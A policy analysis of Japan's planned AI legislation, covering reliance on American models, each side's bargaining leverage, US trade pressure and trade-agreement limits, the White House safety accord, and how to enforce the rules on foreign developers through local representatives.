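Japanese developers can't yet replace the best American models for difficult work. NTT released tsuzumi 2 in October 2025, with about 30 billion parameters, and designed it to run cheaply on a single graphics chip. The model suits a city office that wants to keep residents' records on its own computers, but not a company that needs an AI agent to do a day's programming. Other domestic models are built on foreign ones. The Tokyo company ELYZA, for example, based several of its best-known models on Meta's Llama.

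Many people in Japanese business and politics worry about the country's dependence on American companies. In comments to the Cabinet Office in November 2025, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group led by Rakuten's founder Hiroshi Mikitani, complained that the draft AI basic plan lacked a sense of crisis. It suggested saying more bluntly that Japan had lost the competition in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI as well. In October 2026, experts on the government's reform council called for Japan to secure sovereignty at each of AI's five layers, 日本時事新聞 reported. The five layers are usually energy, chips, data centers, models and applications.

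The government's plans also treat AI as an economic weakness. The Cabinet Office links exporting Japanese AI to reducing the digital trade deficit, the gap between what Japan pays foreigners for digital services and what it earns from them, which was about 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes a budget with more than 387.3 billion yen for a domestic foundation model for robots and other physical AI, and 1.1 billion yen for AI governance. That is about 350 times as much for the model as for governance, though AISI has other funds.

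Even a successful domestic model would take years to reduce Japan's dependence on American companies. Japan's ruling party seems to accept that the country can't build everything itself. In a chapter heading of its May 2026 policy paper, the party calls for a move from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty" (自由民主党). "Sovereign AI" normally means AI that a country builds itself, while "AI sovereignty" can also cover a country that uses foreign models but controls how it uses them and can change suppliers. A law that foreign developers have to obey would help Japan achieve AI sovereignty.

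### Which side needs the other more

A rough calculation shows why a dispute would worry the Japanese government. Suppose five million workers each save an hour a week with one American service, and their time is worth 2,500 yen an hour. If the service left Japan, they would lose time worth 12.5 billion yen in the first week, 125 times the reported maximum fine. The loss would shrink as some switched to a rival, but the disruption would still cost Japan far more than a fine would cost the developer.

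But a threat to leave over such a modest duty would not be credible, because leaving would be expensive for the developer too. If employers paid 3,000 yen a month for each of those workers, the company would lose 180 billion yen a year in revenue, 300 times the 600 million yen a year that the safeguards cost in the earlier example. Its customers would also move to competitors that had stayed.

These numbers are invented, but two real disputes support the same conclusion. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access about four weeks later after adding an age check and more privacy controls. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 because a new law would have made it keep paying publishers for something it considered of little value. The Japanese duties look more like the Italian demands,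 which OpenAI could meet quickly, unless officials order a company to do something very expensive.

Partial withdrawal is a more realistic danger. A developer could keep its ordinary chatbot in Japan but delay its newest model there by several months, or leave Japanese companies out of early trials. Either would hurt Japan's cybersecurity, because whoever gets a powerful model first can use it to find and fix their own software flaws before attackers exploit them.

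Japan has more bargaining power over any single company than over American developers as a group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same Japanese customers, so a company that left would lose them to its rivals. If all three objected to the same order, Japan would have few good alternatives. Japanese organizations could run open-weight models on their own computers, but the best of these are Chinese, and officials might not want them in a power company or a ministry.

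The government could use this competition in its own purchasing by requiring suppliers of Gennai to appoint a representative in Japan and to have no outstanding orders under the AI law. Hogan Lovells expects the government's use of AI to shape what counts as acceptable security and record-keeping, and suppliers may follow those standards with private customers too. A rule that applied equally to Japanese and foreign suppliers would be easier to defend under international procurement rules. However, purchasing requirements would not affect a company that sells only to consumers.

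### Pressure from Washington

No press account of the November outline quotes an American official or a company's response to it. 日本時事新聞's summary of Anthropic's and Google's papers for the 11 November hearing includes no threat by either company to leave Japan.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that target American technology companies. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept such rules. Canada had already dropped its digital services tax in June, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks.

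Japan did not back down in the same way. It put the smartphone law fully into force in December 2025, four months after Trump's August threat, even though the law applies only to Apple and Google. That is the best evidence that Japan can regulate American companies without first getting Washington's approval. But Japan had passed the law before Trump returned to office, and dropping an existing law is more embarrassing than weakening a bill that few people have read. So American pressure would probably work best in the next few months, before the government submits the bill.

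The United States may also take longer to apply pressure than it did in 2025. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs. The administration can still impose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 on countries whose policies unreasonably burden American commerce, but it has to investigate first.

American officials could argue that the bill discriminates against American companies, since the Japanese government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Japan could reply that a threshold based on ability and use applies to any developer that reaches it, including Japanese and Chinese ones. That reply would be weaker if the government set the threshold just above the best Japanese model.

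A digital trade agreement between Japan and the United States, in force since January 2020, also limits what Japan may require. Japan can't make an American company keep its computers in Japan as a condition of doing business there. It also can't make access to a program's source code a general condition of sale, though a regulator may demand the code for a specific investigation if it protects the code from disclosure. The agreement should allow a duty to hand over test results or appoint a representative. A rule requiring every covered developer to give AISI its model in advance would be more open to challenge, although it is debatable whether a model's parameters count as source code.

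The US government now asks AI developers for more than it did when Japan passed its AI law. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

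The accord could help Japan. A company that already pays an auditor to examine its safeguards could send much of the same material to Tokyo, so its complaints about the burden would be less convincing. It would also be awkward for the White House to call safety checks on these companies unreasonable after announcing its own. But American officials could argue that the accord makes a Japanese law unnecessary, although Japan did not sign the commitments and can't enforce them. A company could keep all of them and still refuse to answer the Cabinet Office.

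### Would only Japanese companies carry the burden?

Members of the working group and SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, had worried that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if Japan could not enforce the rules abroad. According to IT之家, Kyodo's coverage of the first draft also raised the problem of how to protect users in Japan in practice if the law covered American developers.

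The working group's draft outline would cover foreign services with enough use in Japan. The rules would formally treat Japanese and foreign companies equally, but they would probably apply mostly to American companies, because few Japanese developers have models powerful enough to qualify. The Japanese firms most at risk may be those that sell access to another company's powerful model.

Enforcement would still be unequal. Suppose a cloud company in Tokyo and a developer in San Francisco both ignore an order to strengthen their safeguards. The order reaches the Tokyo company the next morning, prosecutors can question its managers, and a court can seize money from its bank account. If the developer has no representative in Japan and refuses delivery, its order may take six weeks to count as delivered. Prosecutors can't make its managers come to Tokyo, and a court can seize only what the developer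 owns in Japan. Officials under pressure to show results might well pursue the Tokyo company first.

Requiring companies to appoint a representative in Japan would remove much of this difference. The bill could provide that an order takes effect when the representative receives it, and officials could publicly name any covered company that failed to appoint one. Appointing a representative would cost a large developer almost nothing, and Japan already requires it of foreign telecommunications providers, so Washington would struggle to describe it as a new barrier. The requirement would not help with a provider that has no staff, assets or paying customers in Japan and doesn't care about its reputation there. Japan could do little more against such a company than warn the public and keep the service off government computers. In February 2025, for example, it cautioned ministries about using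 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.
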